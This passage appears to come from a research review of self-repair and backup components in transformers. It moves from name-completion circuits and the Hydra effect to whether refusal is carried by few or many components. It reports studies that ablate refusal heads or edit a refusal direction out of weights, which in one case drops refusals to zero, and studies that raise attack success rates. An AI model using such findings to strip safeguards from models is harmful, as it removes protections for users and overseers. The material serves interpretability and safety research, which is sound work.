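The researchers found the name movers by working backwards from the logits. They replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the direct path to the logits, so that the change could not affect any other head. For three heads, this sharply reduced the gap. To confirm that these heads copy names, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five most strongly promoted tokens in over 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Two more heads instead lowered the logit of whichever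 name they attended to.

The researchers then ablated all three name movers together to check that they had not missed any copies. They used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with the same template but three different names. This preserved the grammar but removed the information about which name was correct. The gap fell by only 5 per cent.

When the researchers repeated the search in the damaged model, heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors. They selected eight and called them *backup name-mover heads*. The number is partly a convention, since they kept heads that belonged to no other group and whose effect exceeded a 2 per cent threshold. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Two others copy both names equally, and the remaining two attend mainly to the repeated name.

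Testing only the intact model would not have revealed the backups. A smaller circuit without the backups and the two opposing heads came within 0.1 logits of the full model's gap, closer than the published 26-head circuit, which was off by 0.46. The researchers therefore also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and comparing the results. The results stayed close when the removed heads were a random subset or a whole class, such as the name movers. But a greedy search found sets of heads whose removal made the results differ by up to 3.09 logits, 87 per cent of the original gap. So even a circuit that includes eight backups does not fully account for how the damaged model behaves.

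### Measuring the hand-off

*Conditional Co-Ablation* mainly proposes a method for finding backups, but it also measures how much each group of heads contributes before and after the name movers are removed. These experiments used zero ablation and a single sentence template.

| Direct contribution, in logits | Intact model | Without name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
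| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Total gap between the names | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The heads' contributions do not quite add up to the total because other parts of the model supply the remaining 0.2 to 0.3 logits. Ablation removed a contribution of 2.52 logits but lowered the total by only 0.28, so self-repair restored 2.24 logits, or 89 per cent of what was removed.

The eight backups account for only about half of this recovery. Their contribution rose by 1.11, while that of the other 133 heads rose by 1.16. Some of the increase among the other heads probably came from the two that reduce the model's preference for the correct name. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that both reduced it less after the knockout, and that one began to increase it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair in this task to these two heads, based on an experiment that ablated the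 name movers in one layer.

Joint removal gives further evidence that the backups matter. Ablating the name movers and backups together, the eleven heads mentioned earlier, caused damage of 1.30, which was 1.9 times the sum of their single effects. Ablating only the name movers caused damage of 0.28, and ablating only the backups caused 0.30, so the interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72. Within each group, the joint damage was slightly smaller than the sum of the single effects. An experimenter who tested the name movers as a group, without the backups, would therefore have found no super-additive damage.

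The eleven heads are still not a breaking set for the task. About half of the gap remained without them, and the model preferred the correct name on 71 per cent of prompts, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The backups also contribute in the intact model, so these figures alone do not show that their *response* to the removal preserves the answer. To test this, the researchers removed the name movers and froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The gap fell by a further 0.57 logits. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, but this control is a weak comparison because it varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 0.37).

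Removing the name movers gradually gives stronger support. When the researchers scaled down the name movers' outputs in steps of 25 per cent, the average damage from also ablating one backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. Randomly chosen heads showed no such rise. The backups therefore respond in proportion to the loss rather than switching on at a particular point. These figures are averages, however, and some of the listed backups barely interact with the name movers.

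The response also depends on which heads are missing. The researchers ablated 16 other trios of heads, chosen to match the name movers in depth and in the damage they caused. After these ablations, the backups' importance grew, on average, no more than that of other heads. Even in the intact model, the backups attend to the correct name about six times as strongly as other heads do, so the information they need is already available to them.

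### The Hydra effect

The name-completion results come from one small model and one artificial task. *The Hydra Effect* reports compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model based on the design of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, and on a different task, factual recall. The researchers used 1,209 prompts from the Counterfact dataset, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the correct answer is baseball. They measured the logit of the model's top answer relative to the average logit across the vocabulary.

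Researchers ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, replacing its output with the output it produced on each of 15 other prompts in turn. For most layers and prompts, the damage was smaller than the layer's direct contribution. One would expect it to be at least as large, because later layers also lose an input they rely on.

To find out why, the researchers measured every later layer's direct contribution again after each ablation. In their detailed examples, one later attention layer contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the *Hydra effect*, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They then added up the changes across all later layers:

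compensation = sum over later layers of (contribution after ablation − contribution before).

In the middle layers, compensation restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit, so ablating an attention layer that contributed 1 logit would lower the final logit by about 0.3. The relationship was closest at a layer just over two-thirds of the way through the model, where it explained 92 per cent of the variation.

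Compensation was more visible in some layers than in others. Early layers contribute almost nothing directly to the answer, but ablating them does great damage because later layers depend on their output. The last layers have few layers after them that could compensate.

Part of the compensation came from reduced suppression of the top answer. Many late MLP layers lower this answer's logit, an effect the researchers call *erasure*. When they ablated an attention layer that promoted the answer, the MLP layers lowered it less. For ablations in earlier layers, the compensation came mostly from other attention layers, but at the depth with the 92 per cent fit, it came almost entirely from reduced erasure. The 70 per cent figure therefore includes reduced erasure as well as the work that backups took over.

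A simplified version of the paper's toy model shows why the distinction matters. Suppose component A adds *x* to a score. With self-repair, component B adds *x* only when A is missing. With erasure, B always subtracts whatever A adds. In both cases, ablating A leaves the score unchanged (at *x* with self-repair and 0 with erasure), and the pairwise interaction is +*x*. But removing A and B together lowers the score by *x* with self-repair and doesn't change it with erasure, so only self-repair provides a second route to the answer. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair in general occurs because ablation releases opposition already present in the intact model.

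The Hydra experiments cannot show how much of the attention layers' response is a true backup, because the researchers never ablated a layer together with the layer that compensated for it. They also measured only effects on the final logits. The later attention layer may also have replaced intermediate information that the ablated layer normally supplies, but testing this would require multiple ablations.

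The experiments show that models can compensate without having been trained with *dropout*, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. *Interpretability in the Wild* had suggested that backups arise from dropout, but the 7-billion-parameter model was trained without it and compensated anyway. Dropout could still have contributed to the backups in GPT-2 small.

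### Less compensation in larger models

Compensation may also weaken as models grow. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, repeated the name-completion experiment in six Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they ablated the leading name-copying heads until they had removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then repeated the ablation with the main backup heads frozen at their outputs from the intact model.

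| Parameters | Contribution removed | Damage | Damage with backups frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

The three smaller models slightly more than made up for the loss, so their damage is negative. In the two largest, about two-thirds of the loss reached the output. Freezing the backups increased the damage in every model, so the larger models still have protective backups, but their overall response offsets less of the loss.

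In the Hydra effect study, by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model recovered about 70 per cent, so size should not be treated as the only factor. The two studies differ in task, model family, type of ablation and size of the ablated unit. Gupta and colleagues tested only one skill on templated sentences, and even their largest model is small by current standards.

### Would refusal recover in the same way?

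These experiments show that compensation occurs in name completion and factual recall, in several model families. In name completion, it can hide most of the importance of a group of heads. None of the experiments measured refusal. The GPT-2 and Pythia models have no refusal training, and whether such training creates backups is an open question.

Refusal is also harder to measure this way. Name completion has one correct next token, whereas a refusal can begin with many words, and a model can start to comply before declining. So a head's direct contribution to the word "sorry" reflects only part of its influence on whether the model refuses.

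Existing ablations of refusal don't establish whether models compensate for a lost component. When Zhou and colleagues ablated a single head, any compensation was too weak to preserve refusal on most requests. On the others, backup heads may have preserved it, or the model's tendency to refuse may have been strong enough to survive the loss of the head. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to measure what the other heads contributed before and after the ablation, then freeze those whose contribution rose.

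The distinction between backups and erasure would also matter for refusals. If other heads take over producing a refusal after a refusal head is ablated, developers could protect this second route. But the refusal may survive just as well because the ablation merely weakens components that normally push towards compliance, in which case there is no second route to protect.

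## What causes the compensation?

Researchers have proposed four explanations for why an ablation does less damage than expected. The model's normalisation step can amplify the remaining signal. Neurons that were cancelling the lost signal can stop doing so. Attention heads that suppress the model's own predictions can suppress them less. Finally, other heads can take over the ablated components' function. Only this last mechanism gives the model a second way to produce the behaviour.

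Rushing and Nanda made the broadest attempt to measure these causes, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They resample-ablated single attention heads in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families while the models read ordinary text, in most cases a million tokens of it. They divided each head's self-repair (the direct contribution removed minus the damage) into three parts:

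self-repair = change in later heads' contributions + change in later MLP layers' contributions + effect of normalisation.

Many heads in the later layers of every model family showed self-repair. The repair was incomplete on average and varied enormously from token to token. For the same head, the model might restore almost none of the lost contribution on one token and more than all of it on another, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads that contributed a lot, the damage from ablation had no clear relation to the size of the contribution.

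### Normalisation amplifies what is left

Before a transformer converts the final state of the residual stream into logits, it divides the state by a number proportional to the state's size. Ablating a head usually makes the state smaller, probably because a helpful head's output points in much the same direction as the outputs of other components. The model then divides by a smaller number, so the outputs of the remaining components have a larger effect on the logits.

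The effect is easiest to calculate for a head with nothing after it except this final division. If *S* is the divisor before the ablation and *S′* the divisor afterwards, then

new logit = (S / S′) × (old logit − direct contribution removed).

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. After ablation the logit is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component's output has changed. If the original logit were 1, the same ratio would restore only 0.01. Normalisation therefore offsets more of the damage when the correct token's original logit is higher.

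Rushing and Nanda checked the normalisation divisor for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2 per cent of tokens where the head contributed most. The divisor shrank on 91 per cent of these tokens under resample ablation, on 99 per cent under mean ablation and on all of them under zero ablation. In Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP layer at the same depth run in parallel, so only normalisation follows the heads in the last layer. Many of these heads still showed self-repair. Zeroing one of them sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been increasing it.

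Across many layers and models, normalisation restored around 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution, but this figure is uncertain. A few extreme values distorted the plain average, so the researchers limited each token's value to between 0 and 100 per cent. They acknowledge that the result could mean normalisation restores more than the whole contribution in about 30 per cent of cases. The paper also gives 30 per cent as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a model restores half of a contribution, 30 per cent of the contribution is 60 per cent of the self-repair.

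The final normalisation multiplies every logit by the same positive factor, so it cannot change which token has the highest logit. It can make an ablation look less damaging when researchers measure a logit gap or a probability. But if the ablation has raised the logit for the first word of a compliant answer above the logit for the first word of a refusal, the final normalisation cannot reverse that order. Normalisation in earlier layers might, because it changes the input to later components.

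### Neurons that stop erasing

The study of the Hydra effect found that late MLP layers often lower the logit of the model's top answer, and lower it less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda call this change *anti-erasure*. Anti-erasure requires the later component to respond to the ablated one. If a third component drove both, the later component would keep erasing after the ablation, and nothing would offset the loss.

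One study traced the compensation to individual neurons by ablating one late head in each of four models and measuring every neuron in the last MLP layer. A few neurons did much of the compensating. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most helpful neuron restored at least 10 per cent of the head's contribution on more than 40 per cent of the tokens examined. In the other three models, the neurons that helped most had usually been lowering the correct token's logit before the ablation, but in Llama-7B only the top neuron had, on average.

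The neurons responsible changed with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 per cent of tokens. Roughly 40 per cent of the neurons in the layer also shifted slightly, but in opposing directions that largely cancelled out. The researchers gave no overall figure for anti-erasure's share of the compensation because small changes to the experiment could have altered it substantially. If refusal works similarly, different neurons may compensate on different sets of harmful prompts.

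### Heads that suppress a prediction

One attention head in GPT-2 small has a similar function for whole words. *Copy Suppression* illustrates it with the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier components predict "love" because the word has already appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the right answer, "war", more likely. To test this account, the researchers deleted everything the head does except these steps. On ordinary text, 76.9 per cent of the head's effect remained.

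In the name-completion task, the name-mover heads predict a name from the sentence, and this head and a similar one lower that name's logit. Ablating the name movers removes the prediction, so the two heads have less to suppress. This reduced suppression accounts for nearly all of the 39 per cent of self-repair attributed to the two heads in the study.

The main suppressing head is also useful in the intact model. GPT-2 small is slightly overconfident in its predictions, and removing the head's direct effect makes it underconfident. The compensation may therefore be a by-product of a mechanism that serves another purpose. The two suppressing heads can also compensate for each other. When one lowers a word's logit, the other suppresses that word less, so ablating the first makes the second suppress more.

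### Two kinds of backup head

Backup heads raise the logit of the correct name. According to *Copy Suppression*, they attend less to a name when the name movers have copied it. When the name movers are ablated, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it themselves.

It is not clear what the backup heads respond to. The researchers removed from what the later heads read the part of the name movers' output that raises the name's logit. This made little difference for most backup heads, so something else in the name movers' output must control them.

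To explain why a model would have such heads, Rushing and Nanda propose the *iterative inference* hypothesis, which they call speculative. It holds that several heads can do the same job, and the first one to do it also writes a signal that the job is done. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head does the job. As evidence, Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads copy names in some ordinary text, and that these heads start copying in the name-completion task when given the residual stream that the name movers read. Some heads also contribute less when their own output is added to their input. But heads that do very basic work, such as attending to the previous token, do not seem to have replacements.

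Some heads on the published list of backups do not behave like backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of ablating each head with the name movers present and with them ablated. Four of the eight listed backups work much like name movers, but for three of those four, the effect differed by at most 0.02 logits between the two conditions. One of the three is in the same layer as two of the name movers, so it cannot receive their output. The original researchers had selected backups by their contribution after the name movers were ablated, so a head that had contributed a modest amount all along could qualify.

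Other heads did change when the name movers were ablated. One head's contribution rose from 0.05 to 0.31 logits, and two more grew by 0.10 and 0.07. Another went from hurting the right answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24, and even the main copy-suppression head went from −1.25 to +0.27. Ablating heads one at a time can find a steady contributor, but it can easily miss a head whose contribution is small until the name movers are ablated.

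### One rule for all of it?

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation, because it involves so many mechanisms and varies so much. Ahmad and colleagues disagree, arguing that researchers missed the common rule because they relied on deletion, which compares only two states, present and absent. Under deletion, a component that switches on when another disappears can look the same as one that responds in proportion to the other's signal. Telling them apart requires testing the signal at intermediate strengths.

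They asked four chat models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether short statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the *core*, carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They then set the core to different strengths, or *doses*:

core activation = midpoint + dose × (own value − partner's value) / 2.

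A dose of +1 leaves the core at its "own value", its normal activation on the statement, so the model is unchanged. A dose of −1 gives the core the "partner's value", its activation on the partner statement. A dose of 0 sets the core to the midpoint between the two, which removes the information about truth.

Suppose a core neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so the midpoint is 3. Zero ablation then gives a dose of −1.5 on the true statement, which goes beyond a full swap, and +1.5 on the false statement, which exaggerates the signal the researcher wanted to remove. The dose from mean ablation averages near 0 over a balanced set of statements, but on individual pairs it was as large as 5.1 in either direction.

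At each dose, the researchers measured how much later parts of the model contributed to the correct verdict. They worked with *directions*, which are fine-grained components such as a single neuron or one output channel of an attention head. A direction's contribution *E* is the fall in the logit gap between "true" and "false" when its activation is replaced with its value on the partner statement. Between doses of −1 and +1, they found that

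E = own + γ × dose.

Here *own* is the direction's contribution when the core carries no information about truth, and the slope *γ* (gamma) is how much the contribution changes with the core's signal. They call a direction with a negative slope a *counterweight*, because its contribution rises as the core's signal falls, and one with a positive slope a *relay*, because it passes the core's signal on.

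One neuron in Mistral-7B follows the line *E* = −0.39 − 0.40 × dose. In the intact model (dose 1), it contributes −0.79, which works against the correct verdict. Deleting the core (dose 0) raises its contribution by 0.40, to −0.39. A researcher who only deleted the core might call this neuron a backup, although it would still be working against the correct verdict. It starts to help only at a dose of about −1, when the core carries the opposite signal. The study's main claim is that the intact model already contains the opposition, and that deletion releases it without switching anything on.

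Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 met the study's criteria for following the rule, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ with a typical error of 9 per cent of the direction's range. Two other results suggest that the responses are a lasting property of the network. Directions whose weights were better aligned with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models). The same responses also appeared in the models before instruction training, so instruction training did not create them.

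### How much does the rule explain?

The results are good evidence that many components respond to the core gradually, but weaker evidence that the response is linear. A direction counted among the 68 if its slope was reliably different from zero, even if a line was not the best description. A curve predicted the held-out doses better than a line did. The curvature was small, and the responses levelled off beyond a dose of −1.

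The lines are also averages over hundreds of statements. If a component switches on abruptly at a different dose for each statement, and those doses are spread evenly, the average is a straight line even though no single response is. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out components that become active only after an ablation.

The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays applies only to the selected directions, not to the models as a whole, because the researchers chose directions that promoted or suppressed words connected with truth and falsehood. In Llama-3-8B, 14 of the selected directions came to support the correct verdict after an intervention. Eight of these had almost no effect in the intact model, so they had no visible opposition to release. The equation allows for this, since *own* and *γ* can cancel at a dose of +1. But these directions also fit what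 other researchers call a dormant backup, a component that does nothing until the core weakens and then helps.

The test on GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit avoids the selection problem, because other researchers had chosen the heads. Ahmad and colleagues used two name movers as the core and found that seven of the ten later heads followed the rule, all with negative slopes. Two others barely responded. The response of the last was curved, but became linear once they also controlled the main copy-suppression head. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next steepest.

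One of the seven counterweights, however, is the third name mover, which promotes the correct name in the intact model. A negative slope therefore shows only that a head contributes more when the core contributes less. This is also true of a backup, so the slope does not show that the head was opposing the answer. The results agree fairly well with those of Vaidyanathan and colleagues. The two listed backups with the steepest slopes are the ones whose effects changed by 0.60 and 0.26 logits when the name movers were ablated.

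The sign of *own* matters more than the sign of *γ* in deciding whether a model has a second route to a behaviour. The Mistral neuron has a negative *own*, so removing it along with the core does no further harm. The GPT-2 head that contributes 0.31 without the name movers does provide a second route, and removing it as well loses another 0.31. Both are counterweights, but only the GPT-2 head could belong to a minimal breaking set with the core.

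### Why the two estimates of normalisation differ

Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the responses they checked, which seems to contradict the earlier figure of around 30 per cent. They measured how much the final division rescaled the model's state at each dose. The 4.5 per cent came from a neuron in Qwen2.5-7B with a contribution of −2.86 in the intact model. At the strongest dose, normalisation multiplied everything by 0.89, which would change this contribution by (0.89 − 1) × (−2.86) = +0.31, but the measured change was +6.94. The contribution also went from negative to positive, which rescaling cannot cause.

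The two figures are compatible because the interventions differ. Deleting a component usually shrinks the model's state, but swapping in an opposite signal can enlarge it. Ahmad and colleagues say that their check does not carry over to deletion. The check also covered only three example neurons in three of the four models.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* tests the role of normalisation by zero-ablating GPT-2 small's three name movers while holding the normalisation divisors at their intact values. The backup heads kept about 80 per cent of their growth in importance, while the other heads' average growth fell below zero. In this task, normalisation accounts for about a fifth of the backups' apparent response and most of the background noise.

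### An experiment that would separate the accounts

The accounts predict different results when researchers weaken a component gradually, hold normalisation fixed, and then remove a second component.

| Account | Second component's contribution as the first weakens | With normalisation fixed | Further damage from removing the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Grows in proportion, never changes sign | Growth disappears | No more than in the intact model |
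| Released opposition | Starts negative, rises towards zero | Rise remains | None |
| Gradual backup | Rises steadily and ends above zero | Rise remains | More than in the intact model |
| Backup that switches on | Stays flat, then jumps | Jump remains | Larger only after the jump |

The experiment needs to record the results for each prompt separately, because averaging them can make the last two rows look the same. It should also include components chosen at random, so that the result does not depend on which words a component promotes.

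*Conditional Co-Ablation* ran parts of this experiment. The backups responded more strongly as more of the name movers were removed, which fits a gradual backup. As a group, the backups also helped the right answer before any removal, so released opposition alone cannot explain their response. But these results combine many prompts and eight heads, at least three of which hardly respond to the name movers.

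None of these studies measured refusal, and Ahmad and colleagues leave it to future work. A version for refusal could use pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, and set the suspected refusal component to values between its activations on the two. The score should be the margin between refusing and complying, because a refusal rate would add its own threshold, which could make a gradual response look like a backup switching on.

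## Is safety behaviour carried by a few components or spread over many?

Researchers must find a refusal component before they can test whether it has backups, and studies disagree about how easy that is. Zhou and colleagues ended most refusals in Llama-2-7b-chat by disabling one well-chosen head per request, while in other models removing many heads has changed almost nothing. If a few components carry refusal, developers could easily freeze them during fine-tuning, but damaging those few would also be enough to end refusals.

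### Many heads, one direction

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives the most detailed count, for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open chat model from the research institute Ai2. It measures how much each component adds to the residual stream along the refusal direction just before the model starts its reply. The score for attention heads includes a correction meant to isolate what is specific to refusal. The top head accounts for 11.7 per cent of the heads' total and the top ten for 45 per cent, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80 per cent.

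MLP layers supply 38 per cent of everything written along the direction, which leaves about 62 per cent for the heads. The top ten heads account for 45 per cent of the heads' share, so they would supply roughly 28 per cent of the total (0.45 × 0.62). This is an estimate, because heads and MLP layers are scored slightly differently.

When contributions are this spread out, removing the leading heads may have no visible effect. Suppose the model's margin for refusing is 3, and the margin shrinks in proportion to what is removed. Removing the top ten heads would lower it to about 2.2, and the model would still refuse. Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, zeroed up to twenty top-ranked heads and changed at most one refusal per model. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that zeroing each of the 336 heads in a small Qwen model, one at a time, changed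 no refusals. Backup components may have contributed to these null results, since some refusal features stay dormant until others are suppressed, but a wide margin alone could explain them.

Refusal in OLMo-3 is spread over many components, but the heads involved act through a single direction. When Reblitz-Richardson edited this refusal direction out of the model's weights, the refusal rate on a held-out set of harmful requests fell from 57.5 per cent to zero.

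Refusal does not seem to be concentrated in a single direction in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Reblitz-Richardson estimated a refusal direction at three points in the model's processing and erased each one. Erasing the first turned only 4 per cent of held-out refusals into coherent compliance, and erasing the second turned none. Erasing the third removed 88 per cent of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent. One possible reason for these failures is that the model's refusals depend on its written reasoning as well as on the prompt. The results show that the usual way of finding a refusal direction can fail, though a suitable direction may still exist.

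### A third of the components, or dozens of heads?

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (ICML 2026) supports the view that refusal is concentrated in relatively few components. It studies four open models with 2 to 24 billion parameters and treats each attention layer and each MLP layer as one component. "Steering" a component means deleting only the part of its output that lies along the refusal direction.

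The researchers first erased the direction from the residual stream at the single layer where this worked best. They then tried to reproduce the effect by steering only some of the components upstream of that layer. Steering 28 to 48 per cent of them, or ten to thirteen components in each model, kept 88 to 101 per cent of the original attack success rate. Steering only the remaining components largely failed in two models, with attack success rates of 1.6 and 3.3 per cent. In the other two, Mistral-Small and Qwen3-4B, the rates were 17.8 and 34.6 per cent.

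In Qwen3-4B, the separate effects of the two groups add up to more than 125 per cent of the full effect. Their interaction is therefore sub-additive, the opposite of what we would expect if the groups backed each other up. This suggests a different explanation for the two higher figures, which the study takes as a sign that these models encode refusal more redundantly. A ceiling on the attack success rate would explain them more simply.

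A threshold could also make refusal look more concentrated than it is. In the intact models, the selected components account for only 50 to 63 per cent of the refusal direction. The rest comes from many components that each add too little to be selected. Deleting the selected components may thus be enough to end most refusals even though they carry only slightly more than half of the signal, while deleting the other components often is not.

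How concentrated safety behaviour looks also depends on the unit counted. Each attention layer contains many heads, so ten to thirteen layers can include a great many components. The ten leading heads in OLMo-3 sit in only five layers, so counting layers instead of heads would have made the model look more concentrated.

Even when studies count the same unit, "few" and "many" can describe similar results. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that most heads contribute little to the refusal signal and a relatively small subset carries it, though less clearly in a Gemma model. The 67 heads in OLMo-3 are also a small subset of the hundreds in the network, but they are still far too many to treat as a single switch.

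### Attention layers or MLP layers?

Findings also differ on which kind of component matters most. In the ICML study, attention layers make the largest individual contributions to the refusal direction, while MLP contributions are smaller and more spread out. Weng, He and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, using 18 pairs of models, each a base model and its chat-trained version.

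They measured words instead of a direction. At any point in the network, one can convert the residual stream into logits as if the model had to answer immediately. Their score is

refusal evidence = log(probability of refusal words / probability of compliance words).

A layer's *refusal writing* is the change in this score when the layer adds its output. Weng and colleagues then subtracted the average change on harmless prompts from the average change on harmful ones, so that a layer doesn't score highly just for favouring refusal words on every prompt.

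By this measure, MLP layers wrote more refusal evidence than attention layers in all 18 chat models. A median of 64 per cent of the MLP layers' positive contribution came from the last quarter of the network, compared with 23 per cent in the base models. The ICML study examined only components upstream of its chosen layer, so it could not measure the contribution of later MLP layers. The two results may therefore describe successive stages of the same process.

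Weng and colleagues found some causal evidence that models detect harm and produce refusals in separate stages. Harmfulness was easier to read from the outputs of attention layers, especially early ones, and was already readable in the base models. Altering early attention outputs shifted the final refusal score. Much of that shift disappeared when they reset the later MLP layers to their original outputs, while resetting later attention layers removed much less of it. If early attention detects harm and late MLP layers turn that signal into a refusal, the two work partly in series, and a study that ablates only heads could miss a large part of the mechanism.

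### Components that work against refusal

A group of components chosen by the size of their effects can include some with opposite effects. One of the ten leading heads in OLMo-3 writes against refusal, although its contribution is only about a twentieth of the other nine's combined contribution in favour. The opposing share is much larger across whole attention layers. Weng and colleagues divided the total writing against refusal by the total writing in favour. In the chat models, this ratio was 0.32 for MLP layers and 1.20 for attention layers, so the attention layers' net direct effect was to lower the refusal score. They may still be essential to refusal because of the information they pass to the MLP layers.

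In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found attention heads whose removal makes reasoning models safer. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability of a refusal from a model's internal state. In several poorly aligned models, this estimate stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. The models had apparently detected the harm, but something then suppressed the refusal.

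To find what caused the drop in the probe's refusal estimate, the researchers gave the probe each attention head's output separately at the point where the drop occurred. A small fraction of heads pushed strongly against refusal. The researchers scaled these *refusal suppression heads* down to zero and rescaled the remaining output to keep the text stable. Ablating the top 3 per cent reduced the attack success rate to below 10 per cent. Before ablation, two of the models had rates of 31 and 32 per cent on one collection of harmful requests, and 38 and 19 per cent on another. When the researchers ablated 10 per cent, the probe's refusal estimate more than doubled.

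The fall in attack success is not conclusive on its own, because a garbled reply also counts as harmless. Yin and colleagues did not generate text with 10 per cent of heads removed, since larger ablations can make a model's output collapse. The higher probe estimate supports their interpretation, but it measures the model's internal state rather than its replies. They also say that self-repair limits what ablation can achieve.

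Heads that serve an unrelated purpose can also suppress refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examines multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, where Llama-3.1-8B tends to pick an answer instead of refusing. Ablating ten heads that promote the answer letter lowered the letter's probability from about 0.77 to 0.65 and raised a measure of refusal from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers had little effect. The rise in refusal was small in absolute terms and smaller still in Qwen3-8B, but it suggests that refusal competes with other behaviours to determine the next token.

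A null result from ablating a group of heads is harder to interpret if some of them promote refusal and others suppress it, because removing them all could leave the refusal rate unchanged even though every head matters. Researchers can check for this by recording the direction of each head's effect and ablating the two kinds separately.

### Sycophancy: the same heads interact in different ways

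Sycophancy is a second case. *Gotta Catch them all* studies Gemma-2-9B-it while it plays characters who agree with people out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict.

When three heads linked to the warm character were ablated in pairs, the model's next-token predictions changed by 1.43 to 1.74 times the sum of the single-head effects. But the pairs with the low ratios mentioned earlier, 0.16 and 0.28, each combined one of these heads with a fourth head. A head's effect can therefore be super-additive with one partner and sub-additive with another, so it makes little sense to call the head itself "redundant".

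Larger groups were just as unpredictable:

| Character's motive | Six heads: joint effect / sum | Ten heads: joint effect / sum | Ten heads, as share of a whole layer's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.18 | 0.96 | 4.4% |
| Approval | 0.17 | 1.48 | 1.6% |
| Avoiding conflict | 0.24 | 1.27 | 1.7% |

Ablating ten heads had 12 to 22 times the joint effect of ablating six. An experiment that stopped at six heads would have shown strongly sub-additive damage and missed this change. The study attributes the low six-head ratios to compensation within the group. As with the pairs, though, the heads' effects may instead partly cancel each other, or heads outside the group may respond to the ablation.

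Even ten heads account for very little of what a whole layer does, which suggests that the computation is widely spread. Yet adding just eight directions to a neutral run recovered an average of 98 per cent of the shift towards the approval-seeking character and 86 per cent of the shift towards the warm one, although results for the warm character varied widely. Removing 32 such directions at a single layer had less than 7 per cent of the effect of removing that layer's whole output. A small set of directions can therefore be enough to induce a behaviour without being necessary for it, and a study that tests only sufficiency will tend to make the behaviour look concentrated.

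These ablations cover only one model and show changes in its predictions, not in how often it flatters users or gives in to them. They are better evidence about how heads interact than about what would make a model less sycophantic.

### Which explanations have researchers tested?

Differences in ablation method, coherence checks, metrics and model generation could help explain the conflicting results on refusal. Researchers have tested the first three to some extent.

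Changing the ablation method can reverse the result within a single model. Editing the refusal direction out of OLMo-3's weights eliminated refusals on one test set. But when Reblitz-Richardson removed the direction from the activations at one layer while the model ran, the refusal rate rose from 62 to 78 per cent. The model switched from compliance to refusal on 33 of 100 harmful requests, and from refusal to compliance on 17. All 50 new replies were coherent, and removing random directions changed none of the decisions. The two interventions also acted at different layers, so the method may not be the only cause of the difference.

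Zhou and colleagues' comparison also suggests that results depend on the ablation method. They found large effects when they blurred what the heads attend to, but almost none when they shrank the heads' outputs, much like zeroing heads in other models. The contrast between "one head is enough" and "twenty heads do nothing" may therefore be due more to the intervention than to the models. However, the method does not always matter, since zero and mean ablation of the answer-letter heads gave similar results.

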